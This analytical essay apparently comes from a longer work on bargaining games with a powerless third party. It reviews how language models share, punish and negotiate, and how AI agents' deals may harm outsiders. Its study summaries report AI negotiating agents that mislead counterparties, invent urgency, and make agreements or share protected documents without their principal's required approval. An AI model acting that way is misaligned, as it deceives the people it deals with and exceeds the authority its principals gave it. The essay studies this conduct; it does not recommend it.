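| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
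|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The requesting group's representative voted no, and everyone got the fallback. The proposer's group received 41 points but could have received 57 from the other compromise. A competent selfish proposer would have offered that compromise.

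Ali then gave one copy of the proposer one extra fact, the number of groups that would gain under each plan. Both copies saw the payoffs, the request and a reminder that the offer needed three votes. Over 60 games, the count raised the number of agreements that benefited everyone from 6 to 31. Picking one of the four plans at random would have put such a plan to the vote about 30 times, so the model with the count did about as well as chance. The model without it did far worse, apparently because it chose the plan with the highest payoff for its own group without working out how the vote would go.

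The improvement is weak evidence of concern for the third group. A selfish proposer who needs every vote has good reason to prefer a plan marked "three", and a proposer could also pick such a plan just because the number is higher. In 17 of the 31 cases, the proposer chose the requested plan over the compromise that gave its own group more. This could be generosity, but both plans showed the same count, and the model may have considered only that. A better test would show the count under majority rule, where the third vote is unnecessary. Ali has not tested that combination with real votes.

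The results also provide little evidence of what a model would do without instructions, because Ali told every representative to maximise its own group's payoff. Two representatives who outvote a third are following that instruction. Each study used a single model in all three roles, so neither shows how different models would treat each other. Qwen also had to pass a competence test before Ali used it. Voters in the Qwen games saw how the offer compared with the fallback only for their own group, which makes them more like responders in the hidden version than in the visible version.

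A group that loses a majority vote is also stronger than a dummy. Its representative can send messages and make requests, and its vote would decide the outcome if the other two disagreed. Nobody knows in advance who will end up outside the majority, whereas Z is outside from the start, and X and Y can leave her with nothing without forming a majority against her.

### Gifts compared with offers

Comparing what a model gives as a dictator with what it offers as a proposer in the ultimatum game is a simpler way to measure how much its giving depends on leverage. People give about 28% as dictators, according to a review cited in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and they offer about 40% in ultimatum games. The 12-point gap is a rough measure, because a veto also lets the recipient express an opinion.

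Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B play both the dictator and the proposer, whose offer the recipient can veto. Three of the four gave more than people as dictators, but only Qwen offered more than people as a proposer. Taken at face value, this means that at least two of the models started from a higher level than people and raised their gifts by less when the recipient gained a veto.

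A model that already splits almost equally with a powerless player has little room to offer more to a player with leverage. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave 46.4% as a dictator when the prompt did not describe its character, so it could add less than four points before offering more than half. A small gap between the two offers is almost inevitable in such a model, whatever the reason for its generosity, and may not mean that the model responds less to leverage than people do.

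Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity under a prompt that made it generous with its activity under one that made it selfish, and found a direction in which the two differed. Pushing the activity in the generous direction raised both the model's gifts as a dictator and its ultimatum offers, and pushing it the other way lowered both. The intervention barely affected the model's answers to three reasoning puzzles with no social content. Because the direction was derived from gifts to powerless recipients, its effect on ultimatum offers suggests that those offers weren't purely a calculation about what the responder would accept. But the intervention may also have changed the model's guess about the responder, so this isn't conclusive.

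For more recent models, ultimatum game results are easier to find than dictator game results. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. Models from Anthropic offered 40 to 50% in the ultimatum game, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. Affonso also ran the dictator game but does not report how much the models gave. The data are public, so someone could calculate the gap between the two games for all 25 models.

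Affonso does report another measure of how cooperation depends on leverage. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a player can punish the other for defecting in round 9, but not for defecting in round 10. The table shows how often several models cooperated in the last two rounds, averaged over ten-round cooperation games of this kind.

| Model | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56% | 57% |
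| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 47% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 30% | 0% |

People typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round. The two Gemini models stopped cooperating completely, as one would expect of an agent that cooperates only while the other player can retaliate. Such an agent would have no reason to give anything to Z, who cannot retaliate.

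It is less clear what the Claude Opus models would do. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 5% of the time after its partner had defected, so its record in round 10 may reflect how many of its scripted partners had just cooperated. It also cooperated in every first round, before its partner had acted, but cooperating then might still have benefited it in the nine remaining rounds. Z cannot act, so Opus 4.6 would have no cooperation from Z to return and none to gain later.

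The models in this table faced only scripted opponents and played each game once against each opponent, so the percentages are imprecise. They may also soon be out of date. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. A company that tests how its agent treats outsiders would have to repeat the test each time it changed models.

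A language model that shares equally with a lone powerless recipient could still give Z much less once a second player with a veto joins the game, as the Dutch experiment suggests people do.

### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four of them with non-reasoning models from the same developers. Each model played the dictator game 100 times. The table gives the recipient's average share.

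| Developer | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 50% | 42% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version) | 47% | 30% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 49% | 28% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking) | 41% | 32% |

In each pair, the reasoning model gave less. GPT-4o shared equally in 99 of its 100 games, while o1 gave nothing in 16. Still, no reasoning model gave clearly less than the human average of 28%, so calling them greedy would be an exaggeration.

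Two models from one developer can differ in many ways besides reasoning. Li and Shirado therefore had GPT-4o reason step by step in a public goods game, where four players each decide whether to put their money into a project that doubles it and shares the result equally. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time when it reasoned through 15 steps. It also contributed much less often when asked to reconsider its first answer. In one trial, the last step GPT-4o wrote for itself was to secure its own interest, which the game did not require.

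Affonso's results do not show the same decline. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time without reasoning and 39% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 29% and 27%. DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated 37% of the time, compared with 31% for its counterpart. This may be because most of Affonso's games were repeated, while Li and Shirado's comparison used single games. Reasoning may help a model notice whether cooperation benefits it, which would discourage giving in a single game and sometimes encourage it in a repeated one. If so, Z would be among the players who stand to lose the most from reasoning, because giving to her never benefits the giver unless Y insists.

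### Punishing an unfair division

Li and Shirado also had models watch one player divide money with a passive recipient, then decide whether to pay to punish the divider. GPT-4o punished in 98 of 100 trials, and the reasoning model o1 did so in 59. Gemini's reasoning version also punished less often than its ordinary one (81 against 100), but DeepSeek's punished slightly more often (100 against 95), and so did Claude with extended thinking.

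Models can be stricter than people when they observe an unfair division and can punish it. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with 4,068 participants simulated by four models. One player divided 30 points with another, and an observer with 10 points could reduce the divider's earnings to zero at a cost of 0 to 9 points. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the cost rose. The models punished rarely at 15 to 15 and often at 16 to 14, and more extreme divisions made little further difference. The cost also affected the models' decisions less than people's.

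This jump seems to come from a rule the models followed, that any departure from an equal split deserves punishment. Envy doesn't explain it well, because an observer with 10 points is behind both players at either division. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, if punishing takes one of the observer's points and she doesn't mind being ahead, she punishes the equal split when α exceeds 0.5 and the 16 to 14 split when α exceeds 0.4. Very few observers would treat the two differently. A wish for equality between the two players doesn't explain the jump either, because punishing a 16 to 14 split leaves them with 0 and 14 points.

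If a model applied that rule as the responder, it would reject (60, 55, 5), so Z's share would matter to X. But the observer's position differs from Y's. She has been offered none of the money and only has to judge someone else's behaviour, while Y would have to turn down 55 points and would leave Z with nothing. Human observers also often punish unfair divisions, but the Dutch responders did not reject offers because Z's share was small.

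The models' behaviour as ordinary responders is another reason for doubt. Li and Shirado asked each model for the smallest share it would accept in a two-player ultimatum game. GPT-4o, which nearly always punished on another player's behalf, gave an average of 10%. A responder that accepts so little provides little protection for anyone unless it holds X to a stricter standard for Z's share than for its own.

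### Whether models recognise the games

The ultimatum and dictator games appear in thousands of papers and textbooks, so a model may repeat what it learned about them in training. People usually offer 40 to 50%, and a model that recognised the game could make the same offer without considering the responder. Affonso replaced the names of the choices with arbitrary letters, which makes recognition harder but does not prevent it. He also planned versions with different cover stories but did not run them on a large scale.

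Recall of human results cannot explain all of the models' choices. People give about 28% as dictators, but the models that answered directly gave 41 to 50%. They did not copy the textbook prediction of zero either. The reasoning models came closer to the human figure. They may have recalled it, or they may have given more weight to their own interest.

Models may also behave better if they can tell they are being tested. *Colosseum* did not measure this directly, but used realistic work settings, such as hospitals and software development, to make it less likely. The three-person game could do the same, for example by having two contractors divide the savings from a cheaper design that a tenant has to live with. If a model gives the tenant much less than it gives a player called Z in an abstract version with the same payoffs, its behaviour in the abstract game is a poor guide to its behaviour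 at work.

One advantage of the dummy's game is that far fewer people have written about it, so a model is less likely to have memorised the answer. The model may still treat it as a familiar game with an extra person added.

### Whether the prompt supplies the motive

Human players have a reason to keep some of the money, but a language model cannot spend its points, so its goal depends heavily on the prompt, the text that describes its task. When Zhang and colleagues changed one word in the prompt, telling Llama to act as a "selfish" rather than a "generous" decision-maker, its average gift as a dictator fell from 49.1% to 22.1%. Wang and colleagues found that giving a model an occupation or another personal characteristic changed its preferences, and that replacing an open question with a list of answers changed all four models' behaviour in about half of the games. According to *Sparks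 of Rationality* (2026), inducing sadness made reasoning models give more to a recipient who could neither reject nor punish.

The share a model gives away changes with the prompt, so no single percentage shows how generous the model is. But the prompt does not fully determine the share, since Llama still gave away more than a fifth of the money when the prompt described it as selfish.

The objection has less force against comparisons made under one prompt. If X gives Z 5 points when she is powerless and 35 when she has a veto, and nothing else in the prompt has changed, the veto caused the difference. The experimenter can repeat the comparison under several prompts. If the prompt tells the model to maximise X's own points, a large difference mainly shows that the model understands what a veto is for, while a small difference under a prompt to be fair to everyone shows that it can follow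 instructions. The most informative prompt would describe X's task and all three payoffs without telling the model whose interests to count.

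## Agents that act only for those at the table

People who send an AI agent to bargain for them rarely give it a neutral prompt. They tell it what they want, the other party does the same with its own agent, and neither is likely to mention anyone else. The two agents then resemble a proposer and a responder told to look after themselves, and anyone else the deal affects is in the position of the dummy (Z).

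### A client with an agent and an outsider without one

A passive client is absent from the negotiation and makes no decisions, but her agent bargains for her and can turn down an offer that gives her too little. An outsider also gains or loses from the deal, but nobody at the table works for her.

Ingersoll and Roomets (2020), in *Bargaining with a partially-incentivized agent*, ran a three-player laboratory game in which an agent bargained on behalf of a passive client and kept a percentage of the proceeds. The researchers varied this percentage and found that raising it did not consistently make the agent a more or less effective bargainer.

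The Nash bargaining solution gives no obvious reason for this. Suppose the agent and the other side divide 120 points, the agent wins s points for his side, and he keeps a fraction p of them. If the bargainers care only about their own money and get nothing without a deal, the solution maximises

p · s · (120 − s).

The fraction p multiplies the whole product, so it doesn't affect which value of s makes the product largest. Nash's rule therefore predicts that the agent will win 60 points whether he keeps 5% of them or 50%. Ingersoll and Roomets found that this rule explained their results poorly and that a new rule, which they call the "minimization of differences" solution, was more promising.

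An invented rule of this general kind shows how the percentage could matter. Suppose the bargainers make the three payoffs as equal as they can, by minimising the sum of the squared differences between them. Then

s = 120 / [1 + p² + (1 − p)²].

An agent who keeps nothing wins 60 points, one who keeps half wins 80, and one who keeps everything wins 60. The client does best with the agent who keeps nothing, because she gets all 60 points, compared with 40 from the agent who keeps half.

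A human agent on commission has a reason to care about his client's share, since his own pay rises with it. A language model earns no commission, so a passive client depends on the model's training and prompt to make it act in his interest. An outsider can't rely on either unless someone has designed it to account for her interests.

### Delegation and generosity

Hiring an agent can also make people less generous to a third person. In three experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals either decided repeatedly how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and often got close to nothing. The researchers argue that people may delegate to avoid direct responsibility for selfish decisions.

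Principals can get this result without asking for selfishness. Some agents might give recipients half of the money while others give nothing. If each principal rehires whoever brought back the most, the generous agents will soon have no clients. Companies could select AI agents in the same way if they compared them only by how much money each makes for its user.

Delegation does not always have this effect. *Self-selecting into being a dictator* describes an experiment in which principals chose whether to divide the money themselves or let an agent do it. Principals who kept the decision gave recipients less than the agents did. This difference may arise because selfish people preferred to decide for themselves, rather than because delegating changes how a given person behaves.

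In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people, in representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States, what they consider appropriate when a model decides for someone. Participants could earn a bonus by guessing the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what people think others approve of. In the first experiment, participants rated 11 ways of dividing £10 with a recipient who had no say. Some read that a person had made the division, and others read that the person had delegated it to a language model.

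Participants judged the model's divisions less appropriate than a person's, although the most common answer did not change. In the ultimatum game, they thought it more appropriate to reject a machine's offer than a human's, but they did not mind a machine rejecting an offer.

People therefore don't seem to think that delegating to a model excuses a stingy division. Their disapproval helps a responder, who can act on it by refusing the offer. It helps an outsider less, especially if nobody who disapproves learns what the agents agreed. The study also didn't cover deals that two agents make at a third person's expense.

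### From the games to AI agents

The games suggest the following argument:

1. Principals tell their agents to serve them.
2. A deal needs only the consent of the principals, which their agents give.
3. An outsider cannot block the deal.
4. An outsider's losses therefore have no effect on the deal unless an agent or a rule counts them.

Suppose a landlord and a builder each send an agent to negotiate the renovation of a flat. The table shows what each design is worth to the landlord, the builder and the tenant, in thousands of euros, compared with no renovation.

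| Design | Landlord | Builder | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 60 | 60 | −30 |
| Middling | 50 | 50 | −5 |
| Good | 40 | 40 | 10 |

Agents who serve only their principals pick the cheap design, because it pays both principals the most. The middling design has the largest total (95, against 90 for each of the other two), so their choice is wasteful as well as bad for the tenant. She is also worse off than the dummy in Güth and van Damme's game, who could not lose anything.

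One objection to the first premise is that principals often want more than money. *Robbing Peter to pay Paul* reports an experiment in which agents could take money from a charity and give it to their principal. A large proportion of principals set profit targets that their agents could meet without taking from the charity. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial marketplace where AI agents traded employees' belongings, one participant wanted his agent to be nice and to help colleagues take up hobbies.

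An agent would still have to act on such wishes. In Anthropic's marketplace, telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on what buyers paid, or on what sellers earned once the researchers allowed for their higher asking prices. A request for kindness might have just as little effect. But one agent obeyed an instruction to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, and other research suggests that some instructions matter a great deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), models bargained as buyers and sellers in a supply chain. How patient the prompts told the agents to be accounted for 90% of the variation in their shares that the researchers could trace to the experimental design. Neither study tested an instruction to look after an outsider.

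A developer can also give a model rules that apply whoever is using it. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, they should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, without representing that party's interests, and should weigh harm to third parties. If a model follows such rules, the first premise is incomplete, because the agent serves its principal within limits that the principal didn't set. The constitution doesn't show how well models follow these rules when two agents could both gain by ignoring an outsider.

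The second premise leaves out the law. Two firms cannot fix prices just because both agree to, and a landlord who has hired a builder may still need a permit. The premise can also fail when an agent agrees to something its principal has not approved. In *Faithful Delegates*, Liu (2026) tested 17 models as negotiators for a simulated principal. The models made agreements or shared protected documents without a required approval in 2 to 23% of episodes.

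As for the third premise, outsiders are not always as helpless as the dummy. A tenant can complain to the authorities, sue, or move out. But she needs to know about the deal, and proposers in the Dutch experiment gave little to anyone whose share the responder couldn't see. Her loss must also be large enough to justify the effort. Liang and Xu report that Walmart already uses negotiating agents for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Someone who lost 2 euros on each of a thousand such deals would lose 2,000 euros in total, but no single loss would be worth contesting.

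These objections weaken the conclusion but don't refute it, because it already allows for agents and rules that count outsiders. It also allows that a deal between two other people can benefit outsiders, though only by luck if nobody counts their payoffs.

### What negotiation studies measure

Recent studies of AI negotiators measure how the parties fare in some detail, but not how a deal affects anyone outside it.

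In December 2025, Anthropic ran a marketplace in which AI agents traded on behalf of 69 employees, each with 100 dollars to spend. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, without consulting the employees. In parallel runs, the company gave some people a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more on average and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less. The median price was 12 dollars.

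Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by the two models scored almost the same, 4.05 and 4.06, so people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. If the parties can't tell they got a worse deal, outsiders who see none of the bargaining have even less chance of noticing when a deal is bad for them.

The scale doesn't measure unfairness to anyone other than the buyer and seller. This is reasonable for second-hand goods, since few other people care who owns a folding bicycle. The closest equivalent to a dummy, the player with no power, may have been a dog whose owner's agent arranged for the dog to spend a day with one of the owner's colleagues. Liu cites a second Anthropic pilot from 2026 in which agents also traded on behalf of employees, and takes both pilots to show that the quality of the model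 affects prices.

Liu's own test covers 18 kinds of negotiation, including disputes with landlords and deals between roommates, where outsiders could easily lose something. It checks five duties from the law of agency: loyalty, staying within one's authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence. Models did poorly, breaching at least one duty in 48% of their agreements. The test also includes a method for detecting false claims to the other side, but the published results don't use it. An agent owes all five duties to its principal, so a model could get a perfect score with deals that put every burden on a neighbour.

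*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents treat the other party. Using 11,200 two-party negotiations with eight models, it compares agents that could consult a simulated user with agents that had only written instructions. Access to the user raised the payout by 13.7% on average. It also roughly doubled the rate at which agents misled the other party about the state of the talks, invented urgency or brought in terms outside the negotiation.

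When the user sent only neutral stock messages, the extra money disappeared but the bad behaviour persisted. The behaviour therefore doesn't seem to have come from users' requests, and it didn't help them. These results give no reason to expect that an attentive principal will make an agent more careful with people outside the deal.

In Liang and Xu's 9,840 negotiations, the agents agreed on a quantity of goods and a payment. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties 19.2% of the time, and the strongest never did. The quantity could also affect the buyer's customers, who might find the shelves empty, but the study measured value and reliability only for the buyer and the seller.

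*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to measuring effects on others. In it, 243 people played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that each player valued differently. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random to make the trade. In one version, players could let a language model act for them. This raised the earnings of players who were not using the model by 21.6%, apparently because the model proposed trades that created more value for both sides.

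This shows that an agent working for one person can help others, but those others were potential trading partners. They could make and reject proposals, so the delegate had to offer them something. A trade between two players could deprive the third of an opportunity, but it could not take her chips. The tenant can't propose or reject a deal, and a deal between others can take away something she already has.

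Researchers could adapt Liu's test to include an outsider fairly easily, because the other side already follows a fixed script. They could offer the model two deals that are worth the same to its principal, one of which costs a neighbour 100 euros. A model that picked each deal half the time would be neglecting the neighbour, and loyalty to its principal couldn't explain why. Researchers could then lower the harmless deal's value to the principal and measure how much of the principal's money the model gives up to spare the neighbour.

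### What bargainers owe someone with nothing to offer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier treats justice as mutual advantage, a set of constraints that rational people accept because each does better when everyone complies. They have no such reason to include someone who can't benefit them in return. Gauthier accepted that his theory leaves out animals and people with severe congenital disabilities. Under this theory, X and Y have no reason to share with the dummy, and a split of (60, 60, 0) does her no injustice.

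His theory also has a rule against bettering oneself through an interaction that makes someone else worse off. This could protect the tenant, who loses 30,000 euros, but not the dummy. But Gauthier thinks it is rational to follow the rule because one expects to cooperate with the people it protects. By that reasoning, the landlord has some reason to follow it in dealing with the tenant, since he wants her rent. The builder has hardly any, since he may never meet her.

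In *Theories of Justice* (1989) and *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), Brian Barry objects that justice as mutual advantage entitles people to what their bargaining power can get them, and can abandon those who most need protection. He thinks rules are just if nobody could reasonably reject them, however weak their bargaining position. The dummy could reasonably reject a rule that gives her nothing merely because the experimenter gave her no move. How much she could insist on is less clear. An equal split looks right when the money is a windfall, as in most of these experiments, but two people who had earned it could reasonably reject a rule that gave a third of it to a stranger.

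Barry's theory has more trouble than Gauthier's explaining why powerful people would comply. Barry relies on a widespread wish to be able to justify one's conduct to others, but the Dutch students showed little sign of it, even though they knew that Z would read their proposals. Gauthier can explain what people gain by being just, but only by leaving out those who have nothing to offer.

Another view is that protecting outsiders is a job for the law, not for the agent. Clients could not trust a lawyer who gave away their money whenever someone else seemed to need it more. Legislators can consider the combined effect of thousands of deals, while an agent may have no information about the people its deal affects. An agent that sacrificed its principal's interests would also impose its developer's moral views on someone who had not agreed to them.

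Barry's theory is compatible with much of this. He wants the basic rules to be impartial but does not expect people to be impartial in everything they do, so an agent can favour its principal within rules that an outsider could accept. The disagreement is about cases that the rules don't cover. Human agents can refuse a task for reasons of conscience, and they may be personally liable for wrongs they commit on a client's orders. Courts cannot hold a language model personally liable, so a victim has to find a responsible person or company. Relying on the law to protect outsiders is therefore more defensible for a large, familiar harm, such as a dangerous building, than for small losses spread over many automated deals.

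### Four remedies and their costs

Four remedies could help the tenant, and each changes a different part of the negotiation. The table shows what would happen if the landlord and the builder cared only about money, followed the Nash bargaining solution and could compensate the tenant. Payoffs are in the order landlord, builder, tenant.

| Remedy | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Cheap design (60, 60, −30) |
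| Disclosure of her payoffs | What the parties know | Cheap design (60, 60, −30) |
| A representative without a veto | Who can speak and make offers | Cheap design (60, 60, −30) |
| A floor of zero on her payoff | Which deals the parties may make | Middling design plus compensation (47.5, 47.5, 0) |
| A veto | Whose consent a deal needs | Middling design plus compensation (31.7, 31.7, 31.7), or no deal |

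Disclosure takes little work and interferes least, though someone has to estimate the tenant's losses and the parties may have to reveal private terms. But it works only on people who care about her or fear exposure. If both principals valued a euro for the tenant at 45 cents, knowing about her loss would lead them to choose the middling design. If only the landlord did, the Nash solution would still be the cheap design. The less generous party would prevail, as he often did in the bargaining model for Vienna. Telling the proposer how many groups would gain helped in Ali's voting games, but every group there had a veto.

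A representative can propose deals the others have overlooked and make it harder for them to claim they didn't know. Representation takes time and money, and some outsiders, such as future tenants, can't tell a representative what they want. An AI representative would be cheaper, but perhaps not reliable enough. In 2 to 80% of episodes, the models in Liu's test revealed the lowest offer their principal would accept. When a scripted agent revealed it, the other side offered that amount, and the principal's gain fell from 70% of the best achievable to nothing. The tenant's representative also has little to bargain with unless she can refuse a deal.

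A floor protects the tenant even if nobody at the table cares about her. In this example, it also makes the outcome more efficient. Compensating her costs 30,000 euros under the cheap design and 5,000 under the middling one, so two selfish principals choose the middling design, which has the largest total. But someone has to set the floor, measure her losses and check that the parties comply. If the parties cannot pay her, a floor of zero forces them to choose the good design, which has a smaller total. If no design meets the floor, the project cannot go ahead. Parties may also treat a floor as all they need to give, as many Dutch proposers did with the 5-point minimum.

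A veto gives the tenant the most, because it makes her a party to the deal. But it also lets her hold out for more than her losses, and the others may refuse to pay. Most of Ali's votes under unanimity ended without a deal. The problem grows with the number of people who must agree. If ten tenants each have an independent 90% chance of accepting a plan, the chance that all ten accept it is only about 35%. Deadlock can also arise because negotiators answer to others. *Bargaining on Behalf of Others and How to Fix It* (Hwang, 2025) applies a model of such bargaining to political gridlock and strikes.

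Weakening the veto might reduce deadlock, but the others might then offer the tenant less than if she had no power at all, as proposers did with recipients who had only a little power. If she has a full veto and the talks fail more than one time in 19, the three together gain less on average than they would from the cheap design. The tenant would still want the veto, because even failed talks leave her 30,000 euros better off than the cheap design does.
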